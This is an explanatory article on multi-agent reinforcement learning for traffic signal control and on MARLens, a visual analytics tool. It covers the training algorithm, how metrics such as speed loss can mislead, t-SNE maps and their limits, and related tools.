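# Visual analytics for understanding multi-agent reinforcement learning in traffic signal control

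## How learning agents control traffic signals

Most traffic signals follow timing plans or rules written by engineers. Researchers also train neural networks to control signals through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries signal changes in a traffic simulator, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts itself towards choices that bring higher scores over time. Usually each intersection has its own learned controller, called an agent, and all the agents in a road network learn at the same time. This is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Researchers usually judge the results by average travel time, the mean time vehicles take to cross the simulated network.

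A low average travel time is desirable, but it does not show how the signals will behave, and the average can improve while traffic gets worse. *LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) compared learned and conventional controllers on the same simulated roads. On a row of three intersections in Cologne, one learned multi-agent controller reached an average travel time of 67 seconds, against 93 seconds for a fixed plan with 10-second phases. But the learned controller served only 1,204 vehicles, compared with 2,791 for the fixed plan.

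Even when every vehicle gets through, the average travel time does not show how delay is distributed among vehicles. The average is 100 seconds if 1,000 vehicles take 100 seconds each, but also if 990 of them take 90 seconds each and the other ten each take just over 18 minutes.

Other summary figures have the same weakness. *MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run in which episode 17 had the lowest speed loss, meaning that traffic across the network was slowed the least. An expert who examined the signals found that two of the four agents had kept the west–east light green throughout the episode, and north–south traffic had backed up into the intersections. The west–east vehicles moved so freely that they lowered the speed loss for the whole network.

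The expert found this with visual analytics, in which a person analyzes data through linked interactive views, supported by computation. A user can click a moment in a timeline to see the state of the roads, each agent's choice, and a replay of the traffic that followed. Zhang and colleagues tried MARLens, a visual analytics system for signal-control agents, on a network of four intersections.

### Phases, observations and rewards

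Each road leading into an intersection is called an approach. A phase is a set of traffic movements that get a green light together because their paths do not conflict, such as straight-on traffic from the west and from the east. Controlling a signal means deciding which phase runs next and for how long.

A learning agent makes this decision repeatedly. Each time, it receives an observation, which is the information about traffic that its designers chose to provide. Queue lengths are the most common part of the observation, according to *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to real-world use. The agent's policy, here a neural network, turns the observation into an action. The simulator then moves the vehicles forward, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. One complete run of the simulation is called an episode.

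Controllers differ in the actions they can take. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes controllers that can pick any phase from those that can only keep the current phase or move to the next in a fixed order. The two schemes are equivalent for the MARLens agents, which have only two phases, one for north–south traffic and one for west–east.

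The reward carries the designers' whole idea of good control, and in MARLens it is short:

reward = −(queue length + 2 × switch)

The queue length is the number of vehicles queued on all approaches to the agent's own intersection. The switch term is 1 if the agent has just changed phase and 0 if it has not. With six vehicles queued, the reward is −(6 + 2) = −8 after a switch and −6 otherwise. The highest possible reward is zero, when no vehicles are queued and the phase has not changed. Zhang and colleagues added the switching penalty because frequent phase changes are hazardous, and chose the weights of 1 and 2 by trial.

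The agent has to learn to maximise the sum of rewards over time, because it would control traffic badly if it chose the best immediate reward at each step. Suppose that six vehicles are waiting at a red light. Holding the phase brings a penalty of 6 now and, if the queue grows to nine, a penalty of 9 at the next decision, for a total of 15. Switching brings a penalty of 8 now, but if only two vehicles remain afterwards, the total is 10. Designers multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.95 and a decision every 10 seconds, a vehicle queued two minutes from now counts a little over half as much as one queued now.

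### How one agent changes its neighbours' traffic

Vehicles that leave one intersection arrive at another. If an agent gives a green light to six northbound vehicles and the next signal to the north is red, the first agent's queue falls by six and the second agent's queue soon rises by six. The second agent's reward drops although it has done nothing differently. Chen and colleagues use the same example to explain that signal control requires planning ahead because clearing one intersection now may congest another a moment later.

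Every agent keeps changing its policy during training. An agent may learn when to expect vehicles from its neighbour, but some episodes later the neighbour may release them at other times. To each agent, the rules of the environment therefore seem to change, which researchers call non-stationarity. Old experience becomes misleading because taking the same action after the same observation no longer leads to the same result.

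Having a single agent control the whole network would avoid the problem. With two phases per intersection, that agent would choose among 16 combinations for four intersections and 65,536 for sixteen. Chen and colleagues note that this approach scales poorly, which is why most network-level work gives each intersection its own agent.

### MADDPG: local actors and global critics

Zhang and colleagues trained their agents with multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm for simulated worlds in which small agents move about and exchange messages. MADDPG's central idea is to let agents use more information while they learn than they will have when they act.

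Each agent has two neural networks. The actor chooses the phase, and its only input is the agent's own observation:

aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is what agent i observes, μᵢ is its actor and aᵢ is its action. The critic scores the choice. For four agents it is the function

Qᵢ(o₁, o₂, o₃, o₄, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

whose inputs are the observations and actions of all the agents. Its output is one number, an estimate of the discounted sum of rewards that agent i will collect from that point on. Every agent has its own critic.

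Training repeats the following steps.

1. Each actor picks an action from its local observation. The algorithm adds some random noise, so that agents also try choices they would otherwise never make.
2. The simulator carries out all the actions together and returns a reward and a new observation for each agent.
3. The algorithm stores the whole event (observations, actions, rewards, new observations) in a memory called the replay buffer.
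4. For each agent, it draws a random batch of stored events and computes a target for the critic: the reward received, plus γ times the critic's estimate for the situation that followed. With a reward of −8, γ = 0.95 and a following estimate of −100, the target is −8 + 0.95 × (−100) = −103.
5. It adjusts the critic to bring its output closer to the target. A critic that gave −90 for this event moves down towards −103.
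6. It adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the critic's score.

The estimates in step 4 come from slowly changing copies of the networks, called target networks, because training a critic to match its own latest output would be unstable. Zhang and colleagues update these copies once every 10 episodes.

The critic handles the drifting environment by taking in the state of the roads and the actions of all agents. Given these, the probability of what happens next depends only on the traffic, not on the policies that produced the actions. In one of Lowe and colleagues' tests, a speaker had to direct a listener to the right landmark. Agents trained with MADDPG reached it 84% of the time, against 32% for the same kind of learner with a critic limited to local information. This is good evidence for the central critic, though it comes from a toy task with two agents and no traffic.

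Step 6 is hard to apply directly to signals because it uses how the score would change if the action changed slightly, and a signal's phases are discrete. In MARLens, the actor therefore outputs a probability for each phase, and the critics take these probabilities as input.

Only the actors are needed after training. Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025) stress this point in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their controller similarly pairs local actors with central critics, though its critics receive all agents' observations without their actions. Because the critics don't run at the intersection, designers can give them data that a roadside controller wouldn't have.

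The division between actor and critic matters to anyone inspecting such a controller. If a queue at a neighbouring intersection affects an agent's critic, it may have shaped the policy during training, but it cannot affect the actor's choice at decision time unless it is also in the local observation. An actor that observes only local queues responds to its neighbours only through the vehicles they send or hold back.

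A shared critic does not by itself ensure that agents cooperate. Each critic predicts its own agent's rewards, and the MARLens reward formula counts only the vehicles queued at that agent's intersection. An agent that pushes its queue onto a neighbour loses reward only if the congestion spreads back, for instance when the road between them fills up. Lowe and colleagues designed MADDPG to work for competing agents as well as cooperating ones.

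The critic's input also grows with the number of intersections. If each agent observes four queue lengths and outputs two phase probabilities, an actor takes 4 numbers as input, while a critic takes 24 for four intersections and 96 for sixteen.

### The MARLens test network

Zhang and colleagues built their test case on the LibSignal library. The test case has four intersections in a 2 by 2 grid, named A0, A1, B0 and B1. A0 and B0 lie on one west–east road, and A1 and B1 on the other. North–south roads join A0 to A1 and B0 to B1. A road's name gives its start and then its end, so vehicles on B0A0 are driving from B0 to A0. All traffic goes straight.

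Each agent makes a decision every 10 seconds. If it keeps the current phase, the green continues. If it switches, all approaches get red for the first 3 seconds so that the intersection can clear, and the new green lasts for the remaining 7. An agent that switched every time would waste 30% of its time on all-red and also incur the switching penalty in its reward.

An episode lasts 1,600 seconds, which makes 160 decisions for each agent. Demand changes every 400 seconds:

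| Stage | Seconds | West–east flow (vehicles per hour) | North–south flow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–400 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 2 | 400–800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 800–1,200 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 4 | 1,200–1,600 | 600 | 1,800 |

A flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour is one vehicle every two seconds, and 600 is one every six. Training stabilized after about 50 episodes, or some 8,000 decisions per agent. Zhang and colleagues then ran a test episode with exactly the same demand, so a good test result is little evidence of how well the agents would handle unfamiliar traffic.

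In the first two stages, only one direction has traffic, so the agents should obviously give it a green light and leave it green. This makes the case useful for judging a visual tool, because a user can tell at once whether a picture of the agents' behaviour makes sense. Stages 3 and 4 require a compromise. The reward counts queued vehicles but ignores how long each has waited, so an agent can leave a single car on the quiet road for a long time before releasing it improves the reward. The agent loses 1 point per decision while the car waits. Releasing it takes two switches, there and back, which together subtract 4 points, and a main flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour adds five vehicles to the queue for every 10 seconds its light is red.

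Real intersections are more complicated. Kwesiga and colleagues model a corridor where each controller has eight phases that run in pairs, including separate phases for left turns, and every phase has a minimum green time. Even so, small synthetic networks are normal in this field. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which about 70% of signal-control studies used synthetic roads.

### Comparison with fixed-time and rule-based signals

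Fixed-time signals run plans that engineers draw up from past traffic counts and schedule by time of day. Actuated signals use detectors and simple rules to extend or end a green when vehicles arrive. Adaptive systems continually recalculate timings from live data. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, describe actuated control as the prevailing practice. They criticize many studies for comparing learned controllers only with fixed-time plans, which are easier to beat.

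MaxPressure is the best known of the rule-based methods that researchers use for comparison. It gives green to the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. Suppose eight vehicles are waiting to go east and six are already queued on the road ahead, while five are waiting to go north with one queued ahead. The pressures are 2 and 4, so the north–south phase gets the green. An engineer can check this calculation by hand, but a neural network computes its choice through thousands of multiplications, and Xie and colleagues point out that none of its parts has to correspond to a traffic concept such as queue pressure.

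In simulation, learned control often outperforms conventional signal control. Kwesiga and colleagues' 2026 controller cut average delay at a hypothetical intersection by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with an optimised actuated signal. In earlier work on a simulated copy of a real corridor with seven intersections, they improved travel time by 24% in the secondary direction of coordination but by only 2% in the primary one, probably because the existing plan already served the primary direction well.

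The margin depends heavily on the learning algorithm and on the controller it is compared with. On a 4 by 4 grid in the LibSignal comparison, the best learned controller averaged 134 seconds and MaxPressure 143. Fixed plans averaged 180 or 258 seconds, depending on the length of their phases. The multi-agent controller that had served so few vehicles in Cologne averaged 228 seconds here, worse than the better fixed plan. Mei and colleagues stopped training after 200 rounds and note that actor-critic methods take a long time to converge.

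More than 60% of the studies in the review *Traffic Signal Control via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use several agents, and 43% base the reward on queues or waiting times, as MARLens does. None of the multi-agent controllers in that review had run on real streets, and success in simulation is a weak guide to how they would perform there. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that most evaluations test a policy only under the conditions it trained in. In its experiments, performance fell under every kind of mismatch introduced between training and test conditions. Another obstacle, according to the 2025 review, is that city planners and policymakers are reluctant to trust a controller whose decisions nobody can explain to them.

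## What users want to know and what the tools record

Even the researchers who train signal-control agents often cannot explain the agents' decisions. Before designing MARLens, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experts about how they worked and what they lacked. Two were professors with more than ten years' experience of signal control and reinforcement learning. Three were researchers who had used reinforcement learning in their daily work for over two years, and the sixth had spent about ten years on multi-agent control and communication. The interviews are therefore good evidence about people who build learned controllers, but readers can infer little from them about the engineers who would have to run the controllers.

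The experts worked in simulators such as CityFlow and SUMO because experiments on real streets could endanger road users and collecting full traffic data would require advanced roadside equipment. During training, they followed a few metrics, such as reward and travel time, as line charts or numbers printed in a terminal. One professor had tried TensorBoard, a common dashboard for plotting training runs, to see how actions depended on traffic, but found it inadequate for understanding the model.

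After training, the experts picked particular moments and looked at the agents' actions, rewards and critic scores, or watched the traffic in the simulator. They had trouble knowing where to look. In the MARLens test case, the four agents make about 32,000 decisions during training. A simulator can display any of these moments, but it gives no overview of an agent's policy and no quick way to find the unusual ones. One researcher told the interviewers, "Sometimes agents become uncontrollable and I don't know what happened exactly."

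### Four requirements

Zhang and colleagues drew four requirements from the interviews:

1. **Summarise training.** Researchers want to see how reward, travel time and similar figures change from episode to episode, so that they can judge whether the agents are improving.
2. **Show each agent's policy over a period.** Traffic changes during an episode and the agents' choices change with it. Users need an overview of both without opening every decision.
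3. **Explain single steps and interactions.** For a given moment, users want a summary of each agent's situation, action and reward. They also want to know how agents influence one another, and what consistent rules connect the traffic to the choice of phase.
4. **Replay the traffic.** Numbers alone make behaviour hard to understand, so users should be able to watch what happened on the roads.

The list partly reflects the interviewers' influence. At first, the experts took interpretability to mean combining learned models with traditional traffic theory, and they did not know the general-purpose techniques for explaining neural networks. They also struggled to say what visual designs they wanted. Zhang and colleagues introduced the experts to these techniques and showed them examples from earlier visualisation studies. Comparing each agent's choices with a known rule such as MaxPressure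 might have been closer to the experts' original idea of interpretability.

### Describing, explaining and predicting

The first three requirements differ in how much behaviour the user looks at: a whole training run, part of an episode, or one decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers similarly, by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of events or a single action. At each scale, a user may want to describe what the agents did, explain why they did it, or predict what they will do in new conditions, and these goals need different evidence.

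A description needs a complete and accurate record. For example, the log of signal phases is enough to establish that two agents kept the west–east light green throughout episode 17. This finding applies only to that episode.

An explanation needs evidence about causes. Suppose the record shows that agent A0 gives west–east traffic a green light whenever the west–east queues at its intersection are long. A0's choices will also correlate with queues at A1 and B1, because both west–east roads are busy in the same stages of the episode. But A0's actor does not receive those queue lengths, so it cannot be responding to them directly. To find out which inputs matter, a researcher can change one queue length in the actor's observation, keep the others fixed, and see whether the actor chooses a different phase. This would explain the actor's choice at that moment. Explaining why training produced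 such an actor is harder, and may require training it again with a different reward.

To predict how agents will behave, users need to test them in conditions that differ from the recorded ones. In *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, for example, Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) trained agents to delay flights in order to reduce overloads, where a sector of Spanish airspace receives more traffic than it can handle. One busy day in July 2019 began with 92 overloads. A model trained for that day left about 5 of them unresolved, while a model trained on five other busy days left about 24. After 500 more training episodes on the new day, the second model also left only 5. Someone who had correctly described the second model's behaviour on its five training days could still have expected much better results on the new day.

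Explanations can still help with prediction by suggesting what to test. If the queue on one approach seems to have no effect on an actor's choices, an engineer can simulate heavy traffic there.

### Developers, engineers and operators

A model developer has to decide whether to keep training or change the reward or the observation. Developers can spend an hour on one episode and retrain the agents if they find a fault. Zhang and colleagues built MARLens for this group, naming researchers in reinforcement learning and traffic signal control as its intended users.

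A traffic engineer has to decide whether a controller is fit to deploy and, later, find out why it performed badly. *SymLight* (2025), which proposes human-readable signal controllers, notes that engineers struggle to validate or troubleshoot learned behaviour and that authorities struggle to justify it to the public. Public agencies also judge signals by system-wide results such as total throughput, travel time and emissions, whereas most learned controllers optimise a local quantity such as the queue at one intersection. Engineers therefore need to see results that the reward leaves out. MARLens ranks episodes by speed loss, queue length, reward and average time, but not by the longest wait or by throughput, which revealed poor service in Cologne despite a low average travel time.

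An operator has to decide whether to follow or override a controller while traffic is moving. The four agents in the MARLens network together make 24 decisions a minute, too many for a person to examine one by one.

Kravaris and colleagues tried their system with experienced air traffic staff over three days and saw how time pressure affects the use of explanations. The operators found the detailed views useful while learning the system, but consulted them much less when working through realistic scenarios. They returned to the views when a solution was complicated, for instance when delays to some flights created a new overload on the route of a flight that had not been part of one, and the agents delayed that flight too. They also asked for explanations that covered many decisions at once. The trial was small and its results are qualitative, but these operators were planning hours or days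 ahead, so someone supervising traffic signals would have even less time for detail.

### From the simulator to the screen

MARLens collects three kinds of records:

- **Network inputs and outputs.** These are what each actor and critic receives, and the phase probabilities or score that it returns.
- **Logs.** Each episode has figures for mean reward, queue length, delay and travel time. For every 10-second decision, the logs also give the queue on each lane and the current and previous actions and phases.
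- **Simulation records.** The simulator saves the signal phases and the position of every vehicle once a second.

The simulation records contain information that the agents never received. The agents observe only queue lengths, which do not include cars that are still moving freely. A user who sees a light turn green just as a group of cars approaches may therefore wrongly conclude that the agent detected them.

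MARLens then computes further features from the records. It makes projections, two-dimensional maps that place similar traffic situations close together. It trains decision trees, branching series of simple tests, to imitate the actors and critics. It also calculates Shapley values, which divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs. All these methods are approximate, so a rule in a tree or a cluster on a map may mislead even if the underlying log is correct.

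The results appear in several coordinated views:

| View | What it draws on | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Training Distribution | Four performance figures for each episode | Summarise training |
| Episode Overview | Vehicle counts on each road, a projection of traffic conditions, phase probabilities | Show policies over a period |
| Episode Detail | Observations, phases, rewards and critic scores at each decision, plus Shapley values | Explain single steps and interactions |
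| Policy Explainer | Decision trees for each actor and critic | Explain single steps |
| Simulation Replay | Signal phases and vehicle positions | Replay the traffic |

A selection in one view updates other views because the records can be matched by episode, time and intersection. For example, if a user sorts the episodes by speed loss in the Training Distribution and picks episode 17, the Simulation Replay switches to that episode.

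In the Episode Overview, each point on the map stands for the traffic at one moment. When the user draws a loop around a group of points, MARLens redraws the road network for those moments. Roads with more vehicles appear in a stronger green. Each intersection has four sectors, and the size of each sector shows how likely the agent was to let traffic through from that direction. In episode 17, the west–east sectors were much larger at some intersections, even when most traffic was travelling north–south.

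The user can then click a decision in the Episode Detail. The Policy Explainer loads the tests that the trees apply to that situation, and the replay starts from the same second. Pointing at a test highlights the corresponding road on the map.

Linked views let a user check a computed explanation against the traffic. If a decision tree's rule refers to a long queue on a road, the replay should show that queue. But all the views draw on the same run, so their agreement isn't evidence of how the agents would handle other traffic.

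### Visual systems for other kinds of agents

Zhang and colleagues discuss two earlier visual systems for multi-agent learning. One is MADDPGViz, which Shi and colleagues published in 2023 and named after the learning algorithm that MARLens also uses. MADDPGViz shows how agents train in a simple two-dimensional world where they communicate with each other.

The other is the air traffic system of Kravaris and colleagues, in which each flight is an agent and a busy day has more than 6,500 flights. At each step, an agent can add up to 10 minutes of delay to its flight. One module, the Solution Explorer, is a table with a column for each airspace sector and a row for each hour. Bars show how many flights enter the sector, and a red line marks the sector's capacity wherever demand exceeds it by more than 10%. A second module, the Sector Explorer, shows individual flights and the reasons for each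 decision, such as the flight's existing delay and the number of overloads on its route. Users can also see arguments against the chosen delay.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why these systems did not suit traffic signals. The first is that the systems mainly present data collected during training and do not analyse in depth how the model makes decisions. This is unfair to Kravaris and colleagues, who trained decision trees to imitate their network and used them to give the reasons shown for each flight. The trees made the same choice as the network in about 90 to 98% of cases.

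The second reason is more convincing. Signal researchers often build synthetic road networks, so they need a configurable tool connected to a traffic simulator. A table of airspace sectors cannot show signal phases or replay a queue. Also, all the flights share one trained network, while each MARLens agent has its own, so a MARLens user has to compare several learned policies that may differ.

Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss, came out of a US Army project with Penn State University. Its main setting is the strategy game StarCraft II, and its intended users include developers, system operators and military commanders. It replays episodes, represents policies as state machines, and groups agents by patterns of activity inside their neural networks. MARLens could not group agents this way with its current records, because it saves only the networks' inputs and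 outputs.

MIXTAPE also splits the reward into its components. If MARLens did the same for traffic signals, showing the queue and switching penalties separately, a user could tell a congested intersection from one that changes phase too often. Games are a common setting for such tools. For example, *A Visual Analytics System to Understand Behaviors of Multi Agents* (Lee, Rhee and Shin, 2024) compares agents that play snake.

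### Newer tools for traffic signals

More recent tools for traffic signals each cover a smaller part of the problem than MARLens. *LightSim* (Su and Deng, 2026) is a fast traffic simulator with a browser-based dashboard. Users can watch a live simulation, replay a recorded one, or load a trained controller and see which phases it chooses. The dashboard colours roads by traffic density and shows queues, throughput and average speed, but it doesn't explain the controller's choices. LightSim models traffic as a flow between short sections of road, not as individual vehicles, so users can't find a single stranded car as they can in a MARLens replay.

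*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents a method for an operator deciding whether to follow an agent's recommendations. Starting from the current traffic, the method samples several actions from the agent's policy and simulates the result of each different action. It repeats this from every resulting situation to build a tree of possible futures, then gives the operator a readable account of the most likely path and the main alternative. Shapley values for a single moment do not show what a choice leads to. The forecast depends on how well the simulator matches the street, and the demonstration has only one intersection, so it does not address how agents affect their neighbours.

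Other researchers replace the neural network with a controller that people can read. Xie and colleagues train a compact formula to imitate a network's actions, then use it to control the signals, with a separate adjustment for each intersection. An engineer can read this controller directly, whereas a decision tree in MARLens only approximates a network that still controls the signals. The engineer would still need a simulation to see how the traffic released by one intersection affects the next.

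## Rankings, timelines and maps that summarise behaviour

A MARLens user begins with a table that has one row for each training episode and columns for speed loss, queue length, reward and average time. Each cell contains a bar, and the user can sort the rows by any column. Zhang and colleagues took this design from LineUp, an earlier tool for ranking items on several measures at once.

The four measures have different units, so MARLens rescales each column to make the bars comparable. A bar therefore shows how an episode did relative to others in the same run. Suppose average queues range from 5 to 50 vehicles in one training run and from 40 to 50 in another. If each column is rescaled from its worst value to its best, the episode with the shortest average queue gets the same bar in both runs, even though the agents in the second run never learned to clear the queues. The table helps users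 choose which episodes to open, but a highly ranked episode may still have gone badly.

### Phase timelines and direction sectors

After the user picks an episode, the Episode Detail shows a horizontal band for each agent, spanning the whole episode. Green stretches mark when west–east traffic had a green light, and purple stretches mark when north–south traffic did. A line chart plots a chosen measure, such as the reward or the critic's score, over the same period.

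Traffic researchers commonly draw each phase on its own row. That takes eight rows for the four MARLens agents and would take 128 for sixteen intersections with eight phases each. Zhang and colleagues tried this layout, then gave each agent a single row with a colour for each phase. Colours become harder to read as the number of phases grows, so the final version adds small icons of the permitted movements when the user zooms in.

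The bands show the signal log directly, without estimation. A user can read off how long a green lasted and how often an agent switched. Whether a long green was sensible depends on the traffic. In the test network, 400 seconds of west–east green is right in the first stage of the episode but useless in the second, when all new traffic travels north–south.

The sectors at each intersection in the Episode Overview show the actor's probabilities rather than the signals that followed. MARLens agents have only two phases, so the west and east sectors always match, as do the north and south ones. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, the four sectors show only one independent number per agent.

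That number can mislead when it summarises many moments. Suppose one actor gives each phase a probability of 0.5 at every decision, while another gives west–east a probability of 1 for the first half of a period and north–south a probability of 1 for the second half. Averaged over the period, both actors have four equal sectors. In the phase bands, the first actor flickers between colours, while the second has two solid blocks.

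### Episode 17

One of the six experts whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed noticed episode 17 because its columns showed the lowest speed loss of the training run but a reward that was not among the best. In the Episode Overview, some agents had much larger west–east sectors even when most traffic was travelling north–south. The phase bands then showed that agents A1 and B1 had kept the west–east light green throughout.

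These two agents control intersections on the same west–east road, which both north–south roads cross. Together they had blocked every north–south route through the network. In the second stage alone, 200 vehicles travel north–south in 400 seconds, at a flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour. Reward and critic score fell quickly for every agent except A0. In the replay, north–south vehicles stuck inside the intersections also blocked west–east traffic.

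Zhang and colleagues do not define speed loss. Their system runs on LibSignal, whose "approximated delay" is the likely match. LibSignal's *Metrics* page gives this formula for a lane with n vehicles:

speed loss = 1 − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / (n × v_max)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the vehicles' current speeds and v_max is the speed limit. The result is 0 if every vehicle is driving at the limit and 1 if every vehicle is stationary.

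This can favour a bad controller. In an invented example, an intersection has four single-lane approaches and a speed limit of 10 metres per second.

| | West–east green held throughout | Green alternates |
|---|---|---|
| Each west–east lane | 4 vehicles at 10 m/s | 3 standing, 2 at 10 m/s |
| Each north–south lane | 20 vehicles standing | 3 standing, 2 at 10 m/s |
| Speed loss, west–east lanes | 0 | 0.6 |
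| Speed loss, north–south lanes | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average over the four lanes | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicles standing | 40 | 12 |

The controller that blocks north–south traffic has the lower speed loss, even though more than three times as many vehicles are stationary. Once a lane has stopped completely, its speed loss stays at 1 no matter how many vehicles join the queue or how long they wait, while the queue length and the penalty in the reward keep growing. This would explain why episode 17 looked good in one column and mediocre in another.

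The result depends on how a program combines the lanes. If it weights every vehicle equally instead of every lane, the blocking controller scores 40/48, or 0.83, and comes out worse. The formula is also undefined for empty lanes. If the program enters 0 for them, the unused west–east roads in the second stage lower the average even though the green there serves nobody.

The expert's explanation was that freely moving west–east vehicles lowered the figure for the whole network. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but Zhang and colleagues don't report separate figures for the two directions, which would have tested the explanation directly.

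Similar disagreements appear in the LibSignal benchmark. In Cologne, one learned controller served only 1,204 vehicles and had an approximated delay of 0.18. Another served 2,792 vehicles with queues a quarter as long, yet its approximated delay was higher, at 0.27. Mei and colleagues warn that this measure is calculated from average speeds and is not the vehicles' actual delay. The formula cannot exceed 1 on any lane, but most of the delays listed for fixed-time and rule-based controllers are above 1, and one is 7.15. The delays for learned controllers are all below 1, so the benchmark probably combined lanes differently for the two groups. Mei and colleagues advise researchers to always report travel time.

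### How t-SNE draws a map

The maps in MARLens group similar records without predefined groups, whereas rankings and bands show quantities chosen in advance. Each point in the traffic map represents a record of vehicle counts, one for each one-way road. If every street carries traffic both ways, a 2 by 2 grid has 24 one-way roads, so each record has 24 numbers.

MARLens reduces these numbers to two coordinates with t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*.

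1. **Turn distances into neighbour probabilities.** Write xᵢ for the list of counts at moment i. The probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

   p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

   where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between the two lists and the sum runs over all moments k other than i. Take three moments with counts of (10, 2), (11, 2) and (8, 4) on two roads. The squared distances from the first moment are 1 and 8. With 2σᵢ² = 4, it picks the second moment with probability 0.85 and the third with probability 0.15.

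2. **Set the width σᵢ for each point.** The user chooses a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. If a point gave equal probability to 30 others and none to the rest, its perplexity would be 30. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ until the point reaches the chosen value, so σᵢ is small where points are dense and large where they are sparse.

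3. **Make the probabilities symmetric.** For n points, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. This guarantees that even an isolated point has some influence on the map.

4. **Scatter the points on a plane and measure similarity there.** Write yᵢ for the position of point i. Similarity in the map is

   qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

   with the sum running over all pairs of different points k and l.

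5. **Move the points to reduce the mismatch.** The algorithm minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only if the two sets of probabilities agree:

   C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Each pair of points acts like a spring, pulling together when the points are too far apart on the map and pushing apart when they are too close.

t-SNE prioritises keeping near neighbours together, because its divergence penalises separating them much more than placing dissimilar moments close together. If a pair has p = 0.1 and the map gives it q = 0.01, close neighbours are far apart and the pair's term is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, dissimilar moments are close together and the term is about −0.02. This second error is penalised only indirectly, because the similarities add up to 1 and a higher q for one pair leaves less for the others.

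The formula in step 4 also stretches larger distances. With it, similarity drops to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of about 9.9, compared with about 2.1 under the bell-shaped formula of step 1 with the width that an earlier version of the method used for its maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the step 4 formula because a plane has too little room for high-dimensional data. For instance, eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane. Without the stretching, moderately different points crowd into the middle and the gaps between groups disappear.

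### What distances, sizes and gaps do not mean

A cluster's size on the map does not measure how varied its members are, because σᵢ adapts to the local density. t-SNE may draw a group of moments that differ by one or two vehicles about as large as a group whose moments differ by ten or twenty.

Gaps in the map are no more reliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) starts from the fact that adding the same constant c to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. In step 1, adding c multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−c / 2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels.

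If squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 100 between them, points in different clusters are ten times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to about 100.0 and 100.5. This almost removes the clusters from the data, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same map. Bergam and colleagues applied this method to measurements of 2,638 cells and built an "impostor" data set with much weaker clusters but an almost indistinguishable map.

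They also proved that tiny changes to the data can produce completely different maps. In one example, they started with 200 equidistant points and changed the map strikingly by altering distances by no more than about 1%. These results are strongest for data with very many dimensions, and the impostors may need almost as many dimensions as there are points. A traffic map built from a couple of dozen road counts is a milder case. Earlier proofs established that t-SNE separates clusters that are sufficiently distinct in the data. Clusters in a traffic map may well be real, but users cannot tell from the map how distinct they are.

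Outliers are a more practical problem for anyone looking for faults. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot draw one point extremely far from all the rest. In experiments, t-SNE often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters, so a rare traffic jam may appear among normal moments on the map.

Some of the empty space comes from how the algorithm moves the points. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) describes an early stage of the optimisation, called early exaggeration, that encourages tighter clumps with more space between them. The map can also depend on the random starting positions. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some data sets clusters and outliers change from one run to the next, while on others the map is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise. Redrawing a map several times can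 therefore reveal clusters that change between runs, but clusters that appear every time may still be spurious.

A better check is to return to the original numbers. MARLens makes this easy for the traffic map, where drawing a loop around some points displays the vehicle counts behind them. Another option is principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto a plane. This can shrink distances between points but cannot increase them, so two groups that are well apart in a PCA map are at least that far apart in the data. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple projections like PCA much more often than t-SNE, which is more common in visual analytics systems.

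### The first and last episodes compared

One of the interviewed experts, a professor, used MARLens to judge whether training had worked. In the episode table, results fluctuated early and then settled, and most of the highest rewards came late. The traffic map had four clusters, joined by points where one traffic stage changed to the next.

The professor selected the first stage, when only west–east traffic enters the network. In the first episode, the sectors at every intersection were nearly equal, and the professor said that the agents seemed to act randomly. In the last episode, all four agents let only west–east vehicles through.

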